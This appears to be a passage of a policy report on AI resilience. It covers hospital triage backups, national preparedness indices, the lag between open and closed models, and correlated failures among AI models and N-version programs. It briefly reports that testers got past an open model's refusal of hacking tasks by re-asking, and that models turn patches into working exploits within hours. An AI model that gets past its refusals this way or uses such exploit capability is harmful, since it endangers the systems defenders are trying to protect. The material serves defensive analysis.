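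Newman and colleagues also objected that maximizing the average yield allows ruinous fires even when the forecast is right. They modeled a planner whose aversion to a loss grows faster than the loss itself. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, a strongly risk-averse plan lowered the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888 and ruled out the loss of the whole forest. They conjecture that this plan would also do better than the yield-maximizing one if a firebreak had a gap or the sparks fell in different places, since its largest patches are smaller. This is encouraging, although they warn that such caution could reduce the average yield more in other models.

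Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not realistically represent any specific system. It does not fit real forests particularly well either, since Newman and colleagues calculate a much smaller share of large fires than foresters observe. The model also assumes a single planner, which societies lack. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the planner with many self-interested players who decide independently, which is closer to how hospitals and firms buy AI services. An owner who does not bear the losses from a neighbour's fire has less reason to leave a firebreak. The general mechanism still seems plausible wherever people concentrate limited protection on the shocks they expect.

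### A hospital with an AI triage service

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI service to sort arriving patients by urgency. Its managers want the department to be resilient, and they specify five things:

- **Function:** every arriving patient gets an urgency category within ten minutes.
- **Shock:** the supplier's service fails without warning.
- **People:** everyone who comes through the door.
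- **Time scale:** the four hours that a bad outage might last.
- **Acceptable loss:** patients who are in no immediate danger may wait another twenty minutes for their category.

A sensible measure is to have nurses on every shift who can sort patients with a paper chart, and to drill them monthly. The table changes one of the five elements at a time.

| Element | Changed to | Recommended measure |
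|---|---|---|
| Function | Reporting waiting times to the health ministry | Store the figures and send them after the outage |
| Shock | An update that makes the service underrate heart attacks in women | Have nurses grade a random sample of patients every day and compare |
| People | Patients who do not speak the local language, for whom the service also translated | Arrange telephone interpreters and print translated question cards |
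| Time scale | Six months, because the supplier has gone bankrupt | Prepare a contract with another supplier, or hire more nurses |
| Acceptable loss | No delay for anyone | Have a nurse grade every patient alongside the service at all times |

The change of shock, from an outage to a faulty update, is probably the most dangerous change to overlook. In an outage everyone knows to fetch the paper charts, but after the faulty update the screens look normal, so a hospital with excellent outage drills could go on sending women with heart attacks back to the waiting room.

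Differences between groups of people are also easy to miss, because an average can hide a long delay for a small group. If one patient in twenty needs an interpreter and waits an extra hour, the average wait rises by only three minutes. A manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the paper charts had worked.

Some measures help with several of these problems. If nurses sort some patients unaided on every shift, they will be ready for an outage, they may notice when the service's judgments drift, and they will still have the skill if the supplier disappears. This takes staff time every day, even when nothing goes wrong. The monthly drill takes less time, but it can prepare staff too narrowly for one kind of failure. For example, a drill in which nurses print their charts from the hospital's network prepares them for a supplier failure but not for a network failure.

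### Scoring a country

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) attempts something similar for a whole country. It proposes indicators in three familiar categories: vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Poor public health counts as vulnerability, emergency services and stockpiles of medicine as coping capacity, and longer-term policies such as training more cybersecurity staff as adaptive capacity. The paper fills in these categories for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, which people might misuse advanced AI to carry out.

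The method comes from disaster planning. In *The Landscape of Disaster Resilience Indicators in the USA*, Cutter (2015) found that existing tools usually combine measures of a community's assets and capacities. They often rely on simple stand-ins, such as using the number of physicians to represent access to health care.

Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia using public data, without attempting an overall score. Some of the figures suggest both strength and weakness in the same area. Australia ranks fifth for health system capacity on one international index, yet it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required security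 practices in 2024.

The hardest problem was judging what level of resilience would be adequate. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an ideal level or collected scores for other countries, and many of their sources were rankings, in which a country can come fifth even if no country is prepared. They ended up with a list of things Australia could improve, including medical stockpiles, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and government cybersecurity.

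The framework broadly specifies the shocks, but not how much loss is acceptable. Without that limit, no score can be judged adequate or inadequate. If a city of one million people has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people and nine in ten are already full, it has 250 free beds. That is enough if a chemical attack puts 200 people in hospital, but not if it puts 1,000 there. At the OECD average, the city would have 460 free beds, still too few for the larger attack. Comparison with other countries cannot establish how many beds the city needs, but a government could calculate the number once it decided which attack it wanted to be able to handle and how many patients it was willing to move elsewhere.

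The choice of shocks also leaves out some risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, and cost more than a billion Australian dollars. Gandhi and colleagues cite the outage as a sign of Australia's dependence on foreign technology. An AI supplier could cause the same kind of failure, but it falls outside their trial, which is about misuse, because it involves no attacker. They also considered adding loss of control over AI as a third risk area, but left it out because the definitions were not yet good enough to use in assessing a society.

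### What a national figure hides

Treating the country as the unit is practical because governments collect national statistics and make national policy. But 2.5 beds per 1,000 people could mean the same provision everywhere, or large city hospitals and remote towns with no beds at all. Training can also vary between hospitals. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, one of the sources in the Australian trial, two had held training for chemical or biological emergencies in the previous year. The sample is tiny, but someone exposed to a toxic gas would depend on whether the nearest hospital had held that training.

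Meerow and Newell saw the same effect within one city. When they combined their results for census tracts, which have about 4,000 residents each, into the much larger council districts, the conflict between the flood plan and the park plan was no longer statistically significant, partly, perhaps, because Los Angeles has only 15 districts, too few to detect any but a strong relationship. Local areas of high priority also no longer showed on the map. Even the tracts were too coarse in places, because a large park on one side of a tract can hide the lack of one on the other.

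A national figure can also fail to show who depends on whom. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a region may survive a drought only because the state sends resources, and that the state's resilience is in doubt if many regions need help at once. Similarly, a hospital that plans to borrow staff from its neighbours during a cyberattack can do so if it is the only one attacked, but not if the attackers use AI to attack all of them in the same week.

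Gandhi and colleagues say others could adapt the framework to regions, cities or sectors, and they want affected communities to help decide which risks it includes. This would help answer the "for whom" question, but adapting the framework to smaller units would require local data, and even national data were hard to find and often out of date.

### When the shock is a surprise

Specifying the shock may seem to defeat the purpose. AI is likely to bring surprises, and resilience appealed to policymakers partly because it seemed likely to help with unforeseen events. Some researchers on cities prefer general resilience for this reason. Meerow and Newell report their argument that focusing on specific threats tends to reduce the flexibility and variety of possible responses, but they also cite research that finds a balance between general and specific resilience crucial. The forest model gives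 the objection some support, since the tuned forest did worst when the sparks moved.

The objection is a good reason to leave the shock unspecified in part of any plan, but not the function or the people. Spare money, versatile staff and a choice of suppliers help to keep almost anything going, including a fraud ring. Carpenter and colleagues themselves recommend resilience as the best way to cope with surprise, but they describe it as a broad basin of attraction "for the socially preferred ecosystem state". Someone still has to say which state that is, and people who fish in a lake may disagree with people who farm beside it.

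AI may change which functions matter, which is a more serious difficulty. Few banks in 2015 would have listed the ability to tell whether a caller's voice was real. Any list of functions will become incomplete and need revision. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a monitoring programme should spend part of its budget on indicators that seem likely to remain useful and the rest on looking for new ones.

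The hospital can prepare for surprises in a similar way. Once or twice a year, an outsider could choose a disruption without telling anyone in the department what it will be. The managers would still know to measure how long each patient waits for the right category, with separate figures for those who need an interpreter.

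## Adaptive capacity and the speed of AI

A surprise drill tests how well a hospital copes. If the managers then change the rota, retrain the nurses or renegotiate the contract with the AI supplier, the hospital has adapted. Its ability to make such changes is its adaptive capacity. Much of the case for AI resilience depends on this ability, but such changes take time, and AI capabilities spread quickly.

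### Coping, adapting and transforming

People cope by using the skills and resources they already have, and adapt by changing those skills and resources. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) defines adaptability, its word for adaptive capacity, as the capacity of the people in a system to influence its resilience. They can move the threshold at the edge of a basin of attraction, move the system away from the threshold, or make the system harder to move. They can also manage how larger and smaller systems affect theirs.

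Managers can treat a murky lake with a chemical that binds phosphate, which may return the water to its clear state without changing the basins. If farmers change their practices to reduce phosphorus in the soil, the basin of the clear state widens. Walker and colleagues count both as adaptability, although the chemical doesn't reduce the phosphorus in the soil.

Transformability is the ability to replace a system altogether, as ranchers in southeastern Zimbabwe did. Decades of cattle ranching had damaged the rangeland, and the terms of trade had worsened. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, the owners combined many ranches into a few wildlife conservancies, removed the cattle and fences, and managed the land together for tourism and hunting.

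Walker and colleagues admit that the line between a changed system and a new one can be unclear. A bank facing callers with cloned voices might cope by having its clerks ring suspicious callers back. It would adapt if it stopped accepting a voice as proof of identity, and it might be transforming itself if it gave up telephone banking. Later work reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change* adds that transformation on a small scale can support resilience on a larger one, so a country's banking system might persist partly because some of its banks had transformed.

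### The adaptive cycle

Ecologists often place these abilities within an adaptive cycle of four phases, a pattern the budworm forest fits well. During growth, a system accumulates resources. During conservation, it ties them up and becomes less flexible. A shock then causes release, a chaotic collapse that frees the resources, and during reorganization new arrangements can form. The next growth phase may resemble the last one or differ greatly from it.

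The adaptive cycle is a weak forecasting tool because almost any history fits it. Walker and colleagues call it a metaphor and say that it does not imply fixed, regular cycling. A system can go back from conservation to growth, collapse straight from growth, or collapse again while reorganizing. They also say that collapse "eventually, inevitably" follows conservation, but they give no time limit, so a system that has not yet collapsed cannot count against the claim.

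The claim that the AI industry is late in the conservation phase of the adaptive cycle and due for a collapse is an analogy rather than a forecast. The cycle is more useful as a reminder to check how much of an organisation's money and staff time is already committed, because the organisation can redirect only the rest.

### How a unit runs out of room

Resilience engineering, the study of how hospitals, airlines and power companies handle trouble, looks at that spare capacity more closely. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorts the uses of the word into four senses:

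- **Rebound:** recovering from a trauma and returning to the previous state.
- **Robustness:** withstanding the disturbances that designers planned for.
- **Graceful extensibility:** stretching to meet a surprise at the limits of the plan, where a brittle system would fail suddenly.
- **Sustained adaptability:** keeping the ability to adapt over many years and many surprises.

Different forms of resilience can conflict. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to rebound.

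Emergency departments are a standard case for graceful extensibility. Suppose one has 20 bays, 17 of them full, and each hour five patients arrive and four leave. It will be full in three hours. A ward could take one extra patient an hour, which would stop the rise, but a transfer takes two hours to arrange. To avoid overflowing, the department has to ask by the end of the first hour, when two bays are still empty and nothing looks wrong. If it waits until it is full, two patients will be lying in the corridor by the time the transfers start.

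A hospital ward that helps another uses its own spare beds, so if every ward is nearly full, none can help. Hospitals often keep few spare beds because empty ones look wasteful. Psych Safety's *Resilience is a Verb*, which summarizes Woods's later work, describes adaptive capacity as something organisations build, use up and lose, and routinely give up for efficiency.

The developers of the Firefox browser had a similar experience with AI. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), open-source projects were receiving many AI-written reports of security flaws that looked plausible but were wrong. Anyone could produce a report with little effort, but a developer had to spend time checking it. Within a few months, the models and Mozilla's methods had improved so much that AI was adding to the developers' capacity. Anthropic gave the team access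 to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 of the flaws the model found. Mozilla warns other teams that they may have to reprioritize everything else to do the same. An organisation that cannot put off other work may be unable to do so.

### The argument for societal adaptation

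Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for adapting to AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defence), or limit the damage after someone is fooled (remedy). They call a society resilient if it has a strong ability to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. In this report's terms, that ability is adaptive capacity.

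The argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance keeps falling, so more actors can build capable systems.
2. As their number grows, controls on what developers build and release become less effective. Governments cannot easily supervise ever smaller developers, some developers release models without safeguards, users can remove safeguards cheaply, and thieves can steal closed models.
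3. Those controls also block useful work. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses is less help to medical students.
4. Society should therefore adapt as well as control.

The conclusion is modest, since Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls and do not propose giving them up.

In 2020, training the language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. With open-weight models available, the cost of running a model now matters more than the cost of training one. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell 50-fold in three years, from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, the small units of text that models process.

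Hardware limits this spread. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's setup for running Kimi K3, a leading open model, lists 64 or more specialised chips. Most people who download the model could not run it on their own hardware, but they could rent the chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. The premise therefore holds, but people who want to run a model at home face an extra delay.

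In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models on hacking tasks and found that safeguards barely hindered them. One model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

Developers of open models can still delay a release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI published a test in which GLM-5.3, by then openly available, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Most defences take much longer than two weeks to put in place.

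Controls at the source work better for the newest capabilities. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. While a closed model leads, its developer can restrict who uses it. Controls therefore delay wider access, and adaptation is a good answer to their weakening only if society can adapt during that delay. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that AI may raise problems faster than society can implement solutions.

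### A twelve-month defence and a four-month lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Suppose a closed model with a dangerous new capability appears today, and work starts at once on a defence that takes twelve months to deploy. Open models reach the same capability in month four, and the defence arrives in month twelve:

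12 − 4 = 8 months late

Other estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models differ. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025. For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry used a different set of tests in October and found six to seven months (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). In the newest general estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was 93 days behind by 3 December, but the lag on release day matters here because that is when the capability became openly available.

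| Estimate | Lag | Delay of a twelve-month defence |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025, general | 3 months | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026, general | 4 months | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026, hacking | 4–7 months | 5–8 months |
| Barry, October 2026, hacking | 6–7 months | 5–6 months |
| Raschka, November 2026, general | about 2 months | about 10 months |

The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, but an attacker can download whichever model is best.

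All these figures depend on benchmarks, and open models may do worse on tests that their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on public and private tests and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month lag is closer to eight months, and the defence is about four months late. The post adds that private testers may have run the open models through outside hosting companies that degraded them, which would exaggerate the gap. None of the estimates is close to twelve months.

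The danger continues after the eight months, even though the defence has arrived. By month twelve, open models have caught up with the closed models of month eight, but the new defence was built for those of month zero. If every advance needs a new defence that takes twelve months, society stays eight months behind for as long as progress continues.

How much that matters depends on the rate of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task an open model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, doubles every 3.9 months. In eight months it would grow by a factor of 2^(8/3.9), or about four. For closed models, which Mozilla estimates double every 5.5 months, the factor would be just under three. Both rates are uncertain. Together they imply that open models will fully catch up within a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of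 the lag rose from three months to four.

### How quickly institutions change

Software makers are among the fastest to adapt, because they can send a fix to millions of machines at once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains that whoever finds a serious flaw usually gives the vendor up to 90 days to fix it before making it public. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who has not yet installed it. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced its first demonstration of an attack on Windows within 31 minutes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the model's eight complete Windows attacks took about 5.7 hours.

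Those were laboratory tests by the model's own developer, but criminals also move fast. Digital Today cites a flaw in the AI tool Langflow that attackers used 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another, Marimo, that they used after less than ten hours. Two cases do not establish a typical speed or show that AI wrote the attacks. They are still worrying for hospitals and factories, which often have to test a fix before installing it and may need to shut equipment down to do so.

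Once an open model can turn a fix into an attack, the time between publishing the fix and installing it matters far more than the four-month lag between models. In response, Mozilla plans to stagger fixes for different layers of the browser's defences, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. An attacker who works out one flaw from its fix would then have fewer clues to the second flaw needed to break out of the browser.

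Laws change far more slowly than AI. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades after people widely understood the harm. Smoking is an extreme comparison, since tobacco companies fought those measures and smokers were addicted. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024, nearly ten times the four-month lag between closed and open models. Many of its duties applied only later.

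The time needed for retraining varies just as much. A hospital can teach its nurses to use a paper triage chart in an afternoon, but a new nurse needs years of training, and a skill that everyone has stopped practising may take even longer to rebuild. Adaptive capacity therefore seems to transfer best to changes that one organisation can make on its own, and worst to those that need legislation or a new generation of staff.

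### Whether AI can speed up adaptation

One reply to this pessimism is that defenders can use AI too. The 271 Firefox fixes are good evidence of this. Mozilla argues that making flaws easy to find removes an old advantage of attackers, who needed only one flaw and could spend months looking for it. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) imagines organisations using AI to find and repair flaws in the software they buy, without waiting for the vendor. The closed models' lead also helps because a developer can give defenders access before attackers have an equivalent, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time.

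AI may not speed up every stage of a defence equally. Suppose a defence is needed within four months but takes twelve: one to find the problem, two to build a solution, three to test it and six to install it everywhere. If AI makes finding and building ten times faster, those three months shrink to about nine days, but the whole defence still takes more than nine months and arrives about five months late instead of eight. For the defence to be on time, testing and installation would have to shrink from nine months to less than four, and much of that time is spent on budgets, shutdowns and getting busy people to agree.

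In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open releases says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. The article also notes that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. But Hugging Face is a technology company, so its success is weak evidence that a small hospital could do the same. Mozilla's case is also favourable, because its own developers write the browser and can send updates straight to users.

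The other reply is that firms adopt AI more slowly than its capabilities advance. Mozilla's report partly supports this. It finds that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones on many tasks, yet 73 per cent of large companies have adopted closed models and only 57 per cent open ones, because deploying and managing a model involves much more than downloading it. These figures are better evidence of which models companies choose than of how quickly they take up AI.

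Slow adoption helps where the harm comes from ordinary business use. Employers cannot replace their junior staff with AI overnight, so governments and universities have some time to protect entry-level training. Slow adoption gives much less protection against fraud or hacking, because criminal groups can adopt new tools without a formal purchasing process, and a few early adopters can do a lot of damage. It may also make things worse, since a hospital that is slow to buy an AI scheduling tool will probably also be slow to buy an AI security tool.

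### Starting earlier and choosing defences that last

A defence that takes twelve months to develop will be ready on time if work starts eight months before the closed model appears. Starting that early requires forecasting, which some agencies have tried. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's research agencies for defence and health, which funded work to protect infrastructure in anticipation of AI that could find software flaws. If a forecast is wrong, the money may have gone to a defence nobody needed.

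It is safer to begin with defences that do not depend on how capable the attacker's model is. A bank that no longer accepts a voice as proof of identity is protected against next year's cloned voices as well as this year's. A hospital that keeps a copy of its records offline can restore them after an attack by almost any model, if it has checked that the copy works. These defences may still take twelve months to put in place, but the bank and the hospital do not have to start again with every new model.

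## Redundancy, diversity and degeneracy

A hospital may keep an offline copy of its records as a spare. Spares are easy to get with AI, because a firm can subscribe to a second model, or have several models write the same program, at little expense. A spare is less useful if it tends to fail at the same time as the original.

### Pumps, crops and the genetic code

Redundancy means having several identical parts, any of which can do the job. A ship with two identical pumps can still pump out water if a bearing seizes in one, but not if both draw power from a generator that has flooded.

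Degeneracy means having structurally different parts that can do the same job. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* takes this definition from the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally (2001) and illustrates it with the genetic code. Cells read DNA in three-letter codons. The four letters form 64 codons for only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several. GGA, GGC, GGG and GGT all specify glycine, for example, so a copying error in the third letter does not change the amino acid. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* gives a simpler example, in which a boat with two engines is redundant and a boat with sails and oars is degenerate. Degenerate parts do the same job only under some conditions, as *Networked buffering* points out, so sails cannot replace oars when there is no wind.

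Response diversity is variation in how parts that do the same job react to a disturbance. The ecologist Thomas Elmqvist and his colleagues made the term well known in 2003. Maize and sorghum can both feed a farmer's family, but sorghum tolerates drought better. Parts with different structures can still respond in the same way, as when a flood destroys both crops.

Tieman and Markou (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. A user who wants one model as a backup for another needs to know whether the second gets right what the first gets wrong, and knowing that they come from different companies isn't enough to tell.

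### Why spares need independence

Suppose a pump fails 1 per cent of the times it is needed, and a plant has three of them. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops all three, such as a power cut. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The probability becomes

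0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or about once in a thousand. The shared cause supplies almost all of it. A fourth pump would cut the independent figure to one in 100 million and leave the other at one in a thousand, whereas a separate power supply for one pump might remove most of the remaining risk.

Independence is also very hard to check. An operator would have to see about three million uses without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that the pumps fail together no more than once in a million uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence for software on which lives depend.

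### Twenty-seven programs and a missile

Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so N-version programming uses versions written separately by several teams. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

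Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and the published statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

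About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so separating the teams had not stopped them from making the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

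Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The programs were short and solved a single problem, and the two claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Using a different language or agent did not remove the overlap. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake. To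 check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs. The average fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program had caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, because voting could not correct the shared mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

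Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the wording of the prompt.

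### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, Falcon, and Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

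Ordinary redundancy was little help. An airline might run three identical check-in servers in three cities. The distance between them protects against fires and power cuts, which usually affect one city at a time. But if all three run Windows and Falcon, they all receive the same file within the same hour. For this cause, close to 100 per cent of failures are shared.

Macs and Linux computers kept running because the faulty file was for Windows. In England, many family doctors lost the system that held their appointments and patient records, so they went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions, which are slow but can't be disabled by a software update.

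Staggering the update could also have limited the damage, and it would have been cheaper than a second system. Many of CrowdStrike's customers had set some machines to run an older version of Falcon, but this setting did not apply to the type of update that failed. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed, provided that someone noticed in time. Staggered updates make identical machines temporarily different, but the last machines wait longer for protection. This delay matters more now that AI can turn a published fix into an attack within hours.

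An AI supplier that changes its model for every customer on the same night creates a similar shared cause of failure. The damage could be harder to notice than a crash, as with the triage update that made a hospital's service underrate heart attacks in women.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Falcon was itself a safeguard. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued that more guards might not make nuclear sites safer, partly because an added safeguard can introduce a new way for the whole system to fail. This happened in 1966, when fuel partly melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit after a piece of zirconium, installed as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the coolant.

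People also behave differently when they know there is a backup. Each of two guards may assume the other is watching, and managers who trust a backup may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Sagan concluded that planners who count the backups but ignore these effects will overestimate safety, though he did not conclude that redundancy is useless.

This applies to people who work alongside AI. Suppose a nurse who sorts patients alone misses 5 per cent of the serious cases. The hospital adds an AI service that catches half of the cases she misses, so together they should miss 2.5 per cent. If she relaxes and begins to miss 12 per cent, together they miss 6 per cent, which is more than she missed alone. The hospital misses more cases with the service than it did before if her own miss rate rises above 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones by having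 nurses sort some patients without the service.

### Whether AI models err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models. One dataset, from the Helm leaderboard, covers 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected at random.

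More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Coming from the same company had a smaller effect, adding about two percentage points of agreement on HELM and seven on the other leaderboard.

These overlaps make it risky to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it graded wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes.

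They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants randomly and independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of this exclusion may be deserved, since firms that judged everyone perfectly would all reject the same people. Even so, the simulation shows that applying to more firms helps much less when their models agree.

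Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, work out what such agreement does to a group of AI traders. Let each of N models make a decision that varies around the right one with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between any two. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

Var = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

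Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second, which does not contain N. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. The table shows the formula's results for these values.

| Number of models | Variance if independent | Variance at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
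| 10 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

At this correlation, an unlimited number of models is worth about as much as two independent ones.

The measurements come from seven models that each responded to 64 trading scenarios. Correlation rose with the models' general capability, and a shared provider was not a significant predictor. The provider result is weak evidence against buying from several companies, because only three or so of the 21 pairs of models could have shared a provider, too few to detect a modest effect like the one Kim and colleagues found. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so the capability result is less certain than its small p-value suggests.

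Ross and colleagues correlate the part of each trade that the gap between an asset's price and its true value does not explain. This is also not quite error, since the scenarios varied price trends and analysts' views too, and capable models might agree because they all respond sensibly to that information.

In the second part of the study, AI traders bought and sold a single asset in a simulated market. The price followed the true value more closely when there were more AI traders, so agreement helped when the traders were right. Ross and colleagues then gave every trader false commentary that the asset was overvalued by 25 to 30 per cent. When all the traders were AIs, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Each simulated market used a single family of models, so the experiment does not show how much a mixture would have helped.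 Unlike the simulation, real markets have many assets and traders who learn from losses.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions. That number exaggerates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any view of what would happen.

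### How much agreement to expect

Any claim that models agree too much needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90 per cent of easy questions correctly and 30 per cent of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60 per cent. Based on these scores alone, we would expect both to be wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of questions. They are actually both wrong on 25 per cent, because both make most of their errors on the hard questions.

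*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this correction to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Garg worked on both papers. Once the baseline included difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The paper also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

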